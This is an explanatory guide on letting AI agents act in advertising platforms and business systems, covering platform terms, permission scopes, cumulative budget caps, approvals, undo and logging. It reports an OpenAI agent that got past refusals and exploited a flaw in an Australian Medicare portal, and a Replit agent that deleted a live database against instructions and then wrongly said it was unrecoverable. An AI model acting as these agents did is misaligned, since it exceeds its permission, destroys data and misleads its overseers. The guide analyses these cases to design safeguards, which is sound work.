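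In May 2025 Slack, the messaging service that Salesforce owns, changed its API terms to prohibit bulk export of messages and the use of its data to train large language models. The technology news site The Information reported in June that the change prevented outside companies such as Glean, which sells AI search across a company's software, from keeping a long-term index of customers' Slack messages. Keeping fewer copies gives thieves fewer places to steal messages from, a risk that the Drift theft showed with tokens. But the messages come from Slack's customers, some of whom had chosen Glean to search them, and Salesforce sells AI products that compete with Glean's.

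If Slack's terms prohibit an index, the retailer risks losing its connection by building one, even if Slack adopted the rule mainly to favour its own products. The platform owner's motive matters less to the retailer than to courts, competition authorities and companies deciding which platform to depend on.

### Meta advertisers who lost their accounts

In early 2026, some advertisers reported that Meta had closed their ad accounts after they connected them to AI tools. *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More*, a post by Meta advertising specialist Jon Loomer, cites several such reports made within about a week. Naman Bansal wrote on LinkedIn that he had lost 17 ad accounts because of AI, and Tomas Kliment told a similar story. Loomer had the impression that only some of the advertisers had recovered their accounts.

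The advertisers reported first-hand that their accounts closed, but they inferred the reason. Loomer doubts that Meta meant to shut out AI tools. His guess is that its systems did not allow for the large number of API calls that agents make. Neither explanation comes from Meta, and Loomer advised advertisers to stop using the tools until Meta clarified its position.

Advertisers also lose accounts for other reasons, such as suspected fraud or a banned product. Suppose Meta closes one in 500 ad accounts in an ordinary month, and 5,000 advertisers connect an agent that month. About ten of them would lose their accounts even if the agent made no difference, and most would probably suspect the agent. The 17 accounts are also weaker evidence than accounts from 17 separate advertisers would be, because Meta may have closed them all in one decision. To find the cause, someone would have to compare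 closure rates between advertisers who connected agents and similar advertisers who did not, or obtain Meta's reasons for individual cases.

Meta bought Manus, a company that makes AI agents, in December 2025, and announced a connection between Manus and its advertising tools just as reports of account closures were spreading. This raised the suspicion that Meta was closing accounts to promote Manus. Loomer noticed the timing but thought such a move would be too aggressive even for Meta.

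On April 29, 2026, Meta launched official connections that let Claude and ChatGPT work in ad accounts. PPC Land (2026) reports that one advertiser called them worthless unless Meta addressed the bans officially. Another asked about using Anthropic's browser extension to control the ordinary dashboard instead, and a Meta employee steered him towards "the authorized, official connection". Advertisers can see from that comment which route Meta prefers, but not why it closed accounts earlier or whether they will keep theirs if they use the official connection. Meta's preference is also awkward for its dispute with Amazon, where it wanted its own agent to keep shopping without a similar arrangement.

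The retailer still has good reason to use the official connection. The official server identifies the agent and the user, whereas Meta's security systems may mistake an agent that operates the dashboard through a browser for an intruder. The retailer could also begin with a small ad account whose loss would do little harm, although this would help less if Meta closed related accounts together. It should keep copies of its campaign settings and past results elsewhere, because it could lose access to both if Meta closed the account.

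### Conditions of official access

Snap states that its developer terms bind anyone who uses its official MCP server, and any agent acting for them. The terms govern how the user may store, process, share and display the data. If an agent or another company handles the data, the user must make sure it follows the terms too, including limits on how long anyone may keep the data and what they may use it for.

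It isn't clear what it means to bind an agent to a contract. An agent can't pay damages, and the Ninth Circuit treated the Comet Assistant as a tool, at least under the computer-crime law. In practice, the obligations probably fall on the retailer.

Suppose a platform's terms require a retailer to delete campaign data after 90 days. The agent fetches the month's results and puts them in a report, which a manager emails to an agency. By then there may be copies in the report, the agency's mailbox, the agent's logs and the records of the company that runs the model. The retailer has to know about each copy and be able to get it deleted. Data-protection law can impose similar duties, but only for personal data, while a platform's terms may also cover total clicks and costs.

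Terms of use can also restrict how the retailer combines its sources. If a platform let advertisers use its data only to manage their campaigns on that platform, an agent that used the data to plan spending elsewhere might break the terms, even if it read only what the manager could see. Someone at the retailer has to read the terms before designing the task, because the permission check during a tool call won't detect such a breach.

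Snap also supports only five registered agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This makes it easier to trace a request to a known product and to shut off a faulty one. But a retailer that uses its own agent, or one from a small developer, can't connect it to the server until Snap adds that agent, even if the retailer's administrator trusts it.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine obtained files that the Australian government had not published. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregated statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance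 programme.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or login details, deleted data, or kept access to the server.

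OpenAI admitted in a public statement, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that its models "took actions we did not intend". It said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, a milder description than the one in its email to Services Australia. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's contact with three other government bodies, including the health institute, appeared entirely normal. A later report that the agent had tried and failed to reach the institute's non-public data makes that contact look less normal than he said, even though the agent obtained only public information there.

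OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach on September 10, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, at least 29 days before the email, while reviewing past agent activity after the July attack on Hugging Face. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

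The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would do this. It is more useful for testing the argument that an agent has permission whenever a server responds to its request. That argument works for ordinary public pages, because people open a competitor's price list without asking, and an owner who wants to keep a page private can require a login.

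In the Medicare case, getting the files did not show that the agent had permission. The server followed the agent's instructions because of a flaw, not because Services Australia had decided to share the files. The agency offered aggregated statistics to the public and refused other requests. Albanese said that the agent met blocks and found a way around them. Those refusals were the agent's best evidence of what the agency allowed, and getting past them did not change that. The agent also lacked permission from its user, OpenAI, which had asked for research on spending and says it did not intend what followed. In the Amazon case, by contrast, customers had asked the Assistant to use their accounts.

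The decision is harder when no block has stopped the agent. Suppose a competitor has put next week's sale on an unlinked page, and the retailer's agent finds it by changing the date in the address of this week's sale. The server returns the page without requiring a password. The competitor probably didn't mean to publish the prices yet, but the agent hasn't bypassed a block. A cautious agent would not try guessed addresses without the manager's approval, because a visitor following the site's links would never have reached this page.

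Because agents routinely retry failed tool calls, they can easily miss a refusal. Retrying is right when the request contained a mistake, but after a refusal it can lead the agent to look for another way in. Websites often mark the difference with a standard status code:

| Code | Usual meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The request contains an error | Correct it and try again |
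| 429 | Too many requests | Wait, then continue more slowly |
| 401 | The request needs a valid login | Use a login the user has approved for this site, or stop |
| 403 | The server refuses the request | Stop and tell the user |

These codes are not fully reliable. Some websites return "not found" for a page they want to hide, and others send a written refusal with the code for success, so the agent also has to read the response. The retailer can still enforce the last row of the table by having the software that carries out tool calls block further requests for a page after a refusal until the manager approves them. A misconfigured website would sometimes hold up a harmless price check, which would take the manager a minute or two to approve.

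## Letting the agent change things

Even when the user and the platform both allow an agent to act, the retailer has to decide how much the agent may do alone. An agent reads when a tool call returns data without changing the outside system. It proposes when it prepares a specific change that takes effect only if someone else carries it out, such as raising the detergent campaign's budget from $1,000 to $1,100 a day. It writes when its own tool call creates, changes or deletes something in the outside system.

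Some tool calls are hard to classify. An agent that creates a paused campaign has written to the ad account, but the campaign is only a proposal as far as the retailer's budget is concerned, because it can't spend anything until someone activates it. Fetching a web page is normally reading, but opening a confirmation link in a supplier's email may place an order. The retailer therefore has to classify calls by their effects, which may not be clear from the tool's name.

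### Ranking changes by the harm they can do

The table ranks four common changes, starting with the easiest to put right.

| Change | Can the retailer reverse it? | Cost of a mistake | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing an ad | Yes, by restarting it | Profit on the sales missed in the meantime | The retailer |
| Raising a budget | The setting, but not the spending | Grows until someone notices | The retailer |
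| Emailing a customer | No | Anything from a brief apology to a leak of private data | The customer and anyone the email mentions |
| Deleting a customer record | Only if a copy exists | Staff time, or the permanent loss of the order history | The customer and the staff who need the record |

The loss from a bad change is roughly

L = c · t + f,

where c is the cost per hour while the change stands, t is the number of hours before someone reverses it, and f is the cost that remains however fast they act. Suppose the agent pauses a campaign that earns $15 an hour in profit at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the manager restarts it at 8 a.m. on Monday. The loss is 62 × $15, or $930, and an alert on Friday evening would have prevented nearly all of it. An email to the wrong person has almost no hourly cost and a large f, so an alert a minute later hardly helps. Alerts work well for paused ads and budgets,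 while emails and deletions need a check beforehand.

The order can change with the size of the action. Pausing every ad on the busiest shopping day of the year may cost more than deleting one duplicate record. Even a small edit can do harm if the agent opens the wrong customer's account, as agents did in the retail tests described earlier.

### Is read-only access safe?

Read-only access guarantees only that the agent can't alter a particular system through a particular connection. The agent may still be able to do harm, though people often assume it can't.

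An agent with read-only access to the CRM can still leak customer data if it has another way to send information out. In ForcedLeak, the agent didn't have to change any customer records to leak data.

A wrong report can also do damage when a person acts on it. Suppose the manager receives the mistaken average from the earlier example, a ROAS of 6.0 instead of about 2.1. She needs 3.3 to break even at a 30% margin, so she adds $5,000 to the budget. If the extra money performs like the rest, it brings in about $10,400 in revenue and $3,120 in margin, a loss of $1,880. The agent only read data, so a limit on its own budget changes wouldn't have prevented the loss. The manager could have caught the mistake, but she saw the same 6.0 that the agent did.

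### How far agents have moved from reading to writing

By late November 2026, Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all had official MCP servers for advertising, according to Bhavin M. (2026) in *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms*. These servers differ considerably in what they let an agent change. Meta's can create, edit and delete campaigns. Ten of the 23 tools on X's server write to live ad accounts, according to Rijo (2026) in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*.

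Google's official server is also no longer read-only. Version 0.0.6, released on November 2, 2026, added four write tools for assets and labels, according to *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets* (Rijo, 2026). Assets are the pieces of an ad, such as headlines and images, and labels are tags that advertisers use to organise campaigns. The new tools are on by default, although Google's guide still described the server as read-only.

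A retailer that chose this server because it was read-only may therefore gain write tools in a routine update. The user may not see a new consent screen, because Google's token already permitted changes. Even adding a label can have wider effects, because advertisers also use labels to control other software. If the retailer has a script that pauses every campaign labelled "clearance", an agent that adds the label to the wrong campaign will cause it to be paused, even though the agent has no tool for pausing campaigns.

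*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of the shift towards letting agents change things. Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. He used a model to sort them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. For servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

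*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's blog post about the study, gives the starting figure as 24%, while the paper gives 27%. Other numbers also differ slightly, such as the share of servers that show signs of being built with AI assistance, which is 29% in the post and 28% in the paper. The two probably use different versions of the data, though neither explains the difference. The paper's 27% is the better figure to cite because the paper sets out how Stein arrived at it. Both versions end at 65%, so the choice hardly affects the trend.

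The 65% figure is based on downloads, so it doesn't measure how much of what agents do is writing. A download records that someone installed a server, and a developer who sets up the same server on ten new machines may add ten downloads without the agent calling a tool. Stein also had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server equally. If a server has five reading tools and five writing tools, half of its downloads count as action, even if its users only read. Browser tools drove much of the growth, and they count as action tools even when an agent uses them only to look up a competitor's price.

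The download figures also leave out servers that run on the supplier's own computers, such as Meta's ads server, because users don't install them. Stein matched only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data and warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

Most of this activity is software work, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service make up 18% of tools, and servers mainly for such work get about 5% of downloads. The trend may reflect how programmers use agents more than how marketing departments do. But some high-stakes tools are becoming more common. Stein's count of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

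A count of actual calls gives a lower share. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server are writes, or roughly 1.6 million of the more than five million calls it receives each working day. Coding agents use them to create work items, add comments and update statuses, and most such changes are easy to correct. Writing is not confined to programmers, since 44% of the users were outside software teams. Atlassian has an interest in showing that agents do real work in its products, and its figure doesn't show how many of the writes were mistakes.

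The two shares are compatible because Stein counts installed tools, while Atlassian counts calls on one company's server. An agent usually has to read several things before it changes one, so most of its calls can be reads even if most of its installed tools are for taking actions.

Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) is a wider census but measures something different. In May 2026 the company, which develops AI models, collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public servers and had a model judge whether each could carry out a whole task from a US government list of occupational tasks. Only 2.6% could. That figure excludes tools that handle one step of a process a person still coordinates, so it doesn't measure how many tools can do damage. A tool that changes a campaign's budget would probably be excluded, but it can still waste a month's advertising money.

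### Rules, scopes and labels

According to Levitan and Patel, an advertiser can use Meta's account rules to let an agent read results but not change budgets, campaigns or the text and images of ads. The advertiser can also start an account as read-only or require approval for changes, then widen the permissions as it comes to trust the agent.

The most useful first setting for the retailer is probably to allow reports, require approval for edits and block budget changes. Since July 2026, companies with many accounts have been able to set these rules for all of them at once through Meta's API. This keeps anyone from forgetting an account, but it also means a badly written rule applies to every account. The retailer should also keep the credential used to set the rules away from the agent, since an agent that can edit its own rules could remove its limits. The rules apply to the MCP server,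 so the retailer can't assume they stop an agent that opens Meta's dashboard in a browser.

X offers a simpler control through the access token. A user who wants a read-only agent leaves out the `ads.write` scope, and X says write tools then fail with authorisation errors. Atlassian lets administrators grant or revoke tools in groups. Its *Supported tools* lists reading, writing, searching, deleting and managing as examples, so a company can let an agent edit work items without letting it delete any.

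In each of these cases, the platform refuses the call. With a "read-only" or "destructive" label on an MCP tool, the server only sends the label to the application that runs the model, and the application may use it to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If the application ignores a "destructive" label on a delete tool, the call goes through and the record is deleted. A wrong label can be worse than none, because an application that trusts a "read-only" label on a delete tool will skip the confirmation it would otherwise have requested.

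Even an honest label can mislead, because people disagree about what counts as destructive. Scalekit, which sells software for connecting agents to other systems, lists 40 tools in its Atlassian connector. It labels 26 as read, 14 as write and none as destructive. The write tools can edit Jira issues and update pages in Confluence, Atlassian's document software. An agent that uses one to replace a page of instructions with a bad summary destroys something useful until someone restores the earlier version.

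### Why a limit on each change is not enough

Suppose the retailer lets its agent raise a campaign's daily budget by up to 10% once a day. The budget starts at $1,000, and the agent raises it by the full 10% every morning.

| Day | Daily budget | Total spent above the original budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | $100 |
| 2 | $1,210 | $310 |
| 3 | $1,331 | $641 |
| 4 | $1,464 | $1,105 |
| 5 | $1,611 | $1,716 |
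| 6 | $1,772 | $2,487 |
| 7 | $1,949 | $3,436 |

Every change obeys the rule, yet within a week the budget has nearly doubled and the retailer has spent $10,436 instead of $7,000. After n changes the budget is

Bₙ = B₀ · (1 + r)ⁿ,

where B₀ is the original budget and r is the limit on each change. The formula has no maximum, because each increase becomes the starting point for the next. After 30 days the campaign could be spending about $17,449 a day.

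Each increase could look justified. In the lift test described earlier, the platform claimed a ROAS of 4.0 when the true figure was 1.6. An agent that relies on the platform's figure would calculate every morning that the campaign is profitable. At a ROAS of 1.6 and a 30% margin, the extra $3,436 of spending brings in about $1,649 of gross profit, so the retailer loses around $1,787.

Even with a limit on how often it can make changes, an agent can raise a budget quickly. Meta allows four budget changes an hour for each ad set (a group of ads within a campaign), according to *Meta Ads MCP ban*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Porter Metrics. At that rate, increases of 10% each would more than double a budget in two hours.

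The retailer needs a cumulative cap, which compares all the changes with one fixed starting point. For a week, the rule could be

(B₁ − B₀) + (B₂ − B₀) + … + (B₇ − B₀) ≤ C,

where C is the most the retailer is willing to spend above its plan. If C is $500, the agent can still raise the budget to $1,100 and then $1,210. That uses up $310 and leaves $190, so on the third day the budget can be at most $1,190. If the agent uses the full amount, the budget has to return to $1,000 for the rest of the week unless the manager approves more.

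The cap also has to cover all campaigns together. Otherwise an agent with ten campaigns could overspend by $500 on each, or create an eleventh that has no original budget for comparison. A cap on total spending would still let the agent move money from a good campaign to a bad one, so the retailer should also limit how much it can move.

Ad platforms have their own spending limits. MCP.Directory's *AI Ad Management 2026* lists an account spending limit on Meta and an account-level budget on Google. These are useful as a last resort. If a retailer normally spends $40,000 a month and sets the limit at $50,000, one runaway campaign can waste $10,000 before the limit takes effect, and the good campaigns may then stop too. Software outside the model has to enforce a tighter cap, and the agent must not have permission to change either limit.

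### Do people check what they approve?

An employee who approves each change can catch mistakes that no fixed limit anticipates, but only if she checks the change before approving it. The best available figures on how people handle such approvals come from coding. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. A study it published in February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any such requests in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

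The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many people approved without checking, because a careful user would also have approved 93% of the requests if that share were sensible. The second result is clearer, because users who skip approval don't see individual requests to review. But experienced users may skip approval partly because they have learned to supervise in other ways, such as interrupting the agent when it goes wrong. Programmers can also undo most edits to code, so a marketing manager might be more careful with money than they are with code. She might also be less careful if she understands the requests less well.

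The retailer could test its approval process by adding deliberately wrong proposals, such as a budget increase for a campaign that has sold nothing, and blocking them even if the manager approves them. If she approves 12 of 20 in a month, she is catching about 40% of mistakes. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, but even at 61% the retailer would know not to rely on approval alone.

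A manager who gets too many requests can't realistically check each one carefully. At two minutes each, 50 requests take an hour and 40 minutes of her day. If the agent may make small, reversible changes alone and only five requests need her approval, she can spend ten minutes on each and still save time. Stein expects review to get harder as agents use general tools such as browsers. The manager can easily judge a request to "set the daily budget to $1,100", but she can't tell much about what will happen next from a request to click a button.

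### Previews, staged changes and undo

A good preview gives the manager enough information to decide whether to refuse a change. For a budget increase, it would show the account and campaign, the old and new amounts, and how much of the weekly cap the change would use. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should build the preview from the tool call, because if a planted instruction has misled the model, its description of the change may be misleading too.

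The preview can also go out of date. Suppose the agent proposes raising a budget from $1,000 to $1,100, and a colleague cuts it to $500 before the manager approves. The approved change would now more than double the budget. The software should check that the old value still holds and ask the manager again if it doesn't.

With staging, the agent prepares a change and a person puts it into effect. Every campaign that an agent creates through X's server stays paused until a person activates it. An unofficial server described in PyPI's *Google Ads MCP Server* also creates campaigns paused, but it gives the agent a tool for enabling them. The agent can therefore start a campaign right after creating it, so the pause protects against little more than an accidental launch. Staging new campaigns also doesn't stop the agent from editing campaigns that are already running.

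The software should save the old value before each write so that someone can undo the change. Undoing it should restore only the field the agent changed. If the agent changed a customer's address on Monday and the customer corrected her phone number on Tuesday, restoring the whole record as it was before the agent's change would erase her correction.

A delay makes some irreversible actions reversible. The retailer could hold each email for 15 minutes before sending it, or hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it. The delay would hardly matter for a newsletter, but it would annoy a customer waiting for a password reset.

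### The deletion of a production database

Vallaeys (2026), in *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads*, compares today's agents with the scripts that advertisers used to change their Google Ads accounts from 2012, and treats that period as a warning about automation without guardrails. Stein notes that, outside advertising, mistakes by deployed agents have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

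In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would separate agents' development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's context, like the "read-only" label on a tool, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The case also shows why an agent's account of its own mistake is a poor guide to recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent's account, he might have given up on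 data he could still recover.

The application was an experiment, so the damage was smaller than the same mistake would cause in a retailer's CRM. One case can't show how often agents delete data, but a company can still apply Replit's remedy by giving an agent a copy of the CRM to work on until the agent has shown that it can do the task.

### What the log has to record

Suppose the manager finds on Monday that an ad budget has risen from $1,000 to $1,949. If the agent uses her login, the account's history may show only her name, so the log needs an entry like the following for each change.

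| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who gave the task | Marketing manager, Monday, 9:02 |
| Which program acted | Budget agent, version 3, and the name of its model |
| The tool call | Set daily budget, campaign 4417, German account |
| Old and new values | $1,000 and $1,100 |
| What the agent had read | Campaign report fetched at 9:03 |
| Who approved it | Nobody, because the change was within the agent's limit |
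| The result | The platform accepted the change at 9:04 |

When an agent makes a bad change, the report it read is as important to examine as the change itself. If the report was wrong, the retailer has to fix the query or the data behind it. If the report was right, the fault lies in the agent's reasoning or in the limits the retailer set.

Platforms provide part of this record. Atlassian gives administrators logs of how AI applications use their company's data. Meta logs account changes and, in its guidelines for automated tools, asks agents to identify themselves in the header of every request. But a program writes its own header, so the identification can be missing because the agent was badly made, or deliberately falsified. If an agent operates the dashboard through the manager's browser, its actions may look exactly like hers.

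The retailer should also keep its own log somewhere the agent can't write to. Glama describes an unofficial Google Ads server that records every call in a file on the user's computer, but a coding agent with access to that computer could alter or delete the file.

### Who pays for a mistake

When an agent's mistake harms a customer, the company that used the agent will usually have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was a small claim and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a retailer whose agent promises a customer a discount should expect a similar argument to fail.

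The $3,436 of extra advertising is harder to recover. The platform showed the ads that the retailer's account ordered, so it has a strong claim to the money. The retailer might recover some of the loss from the agent's supplier, depending on the contract and on what went wrong. The log would support the retailer's claim if the supplier's software ignored a cap that the retailer had set, but if the retailer never set one, the log would show that the agent never exceeded its permission.

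Within the company, it is reasonable to hold the manager who approved the changes responsible if she had a clear preview, enough time and the authority to refuse. If she had to approve 50 changes a day on top of her other work, the person who designed the process bears more of the blame. Before connecting the agent, the retailer should name someone to be responsible for its limits and give that person the power to switch it off.
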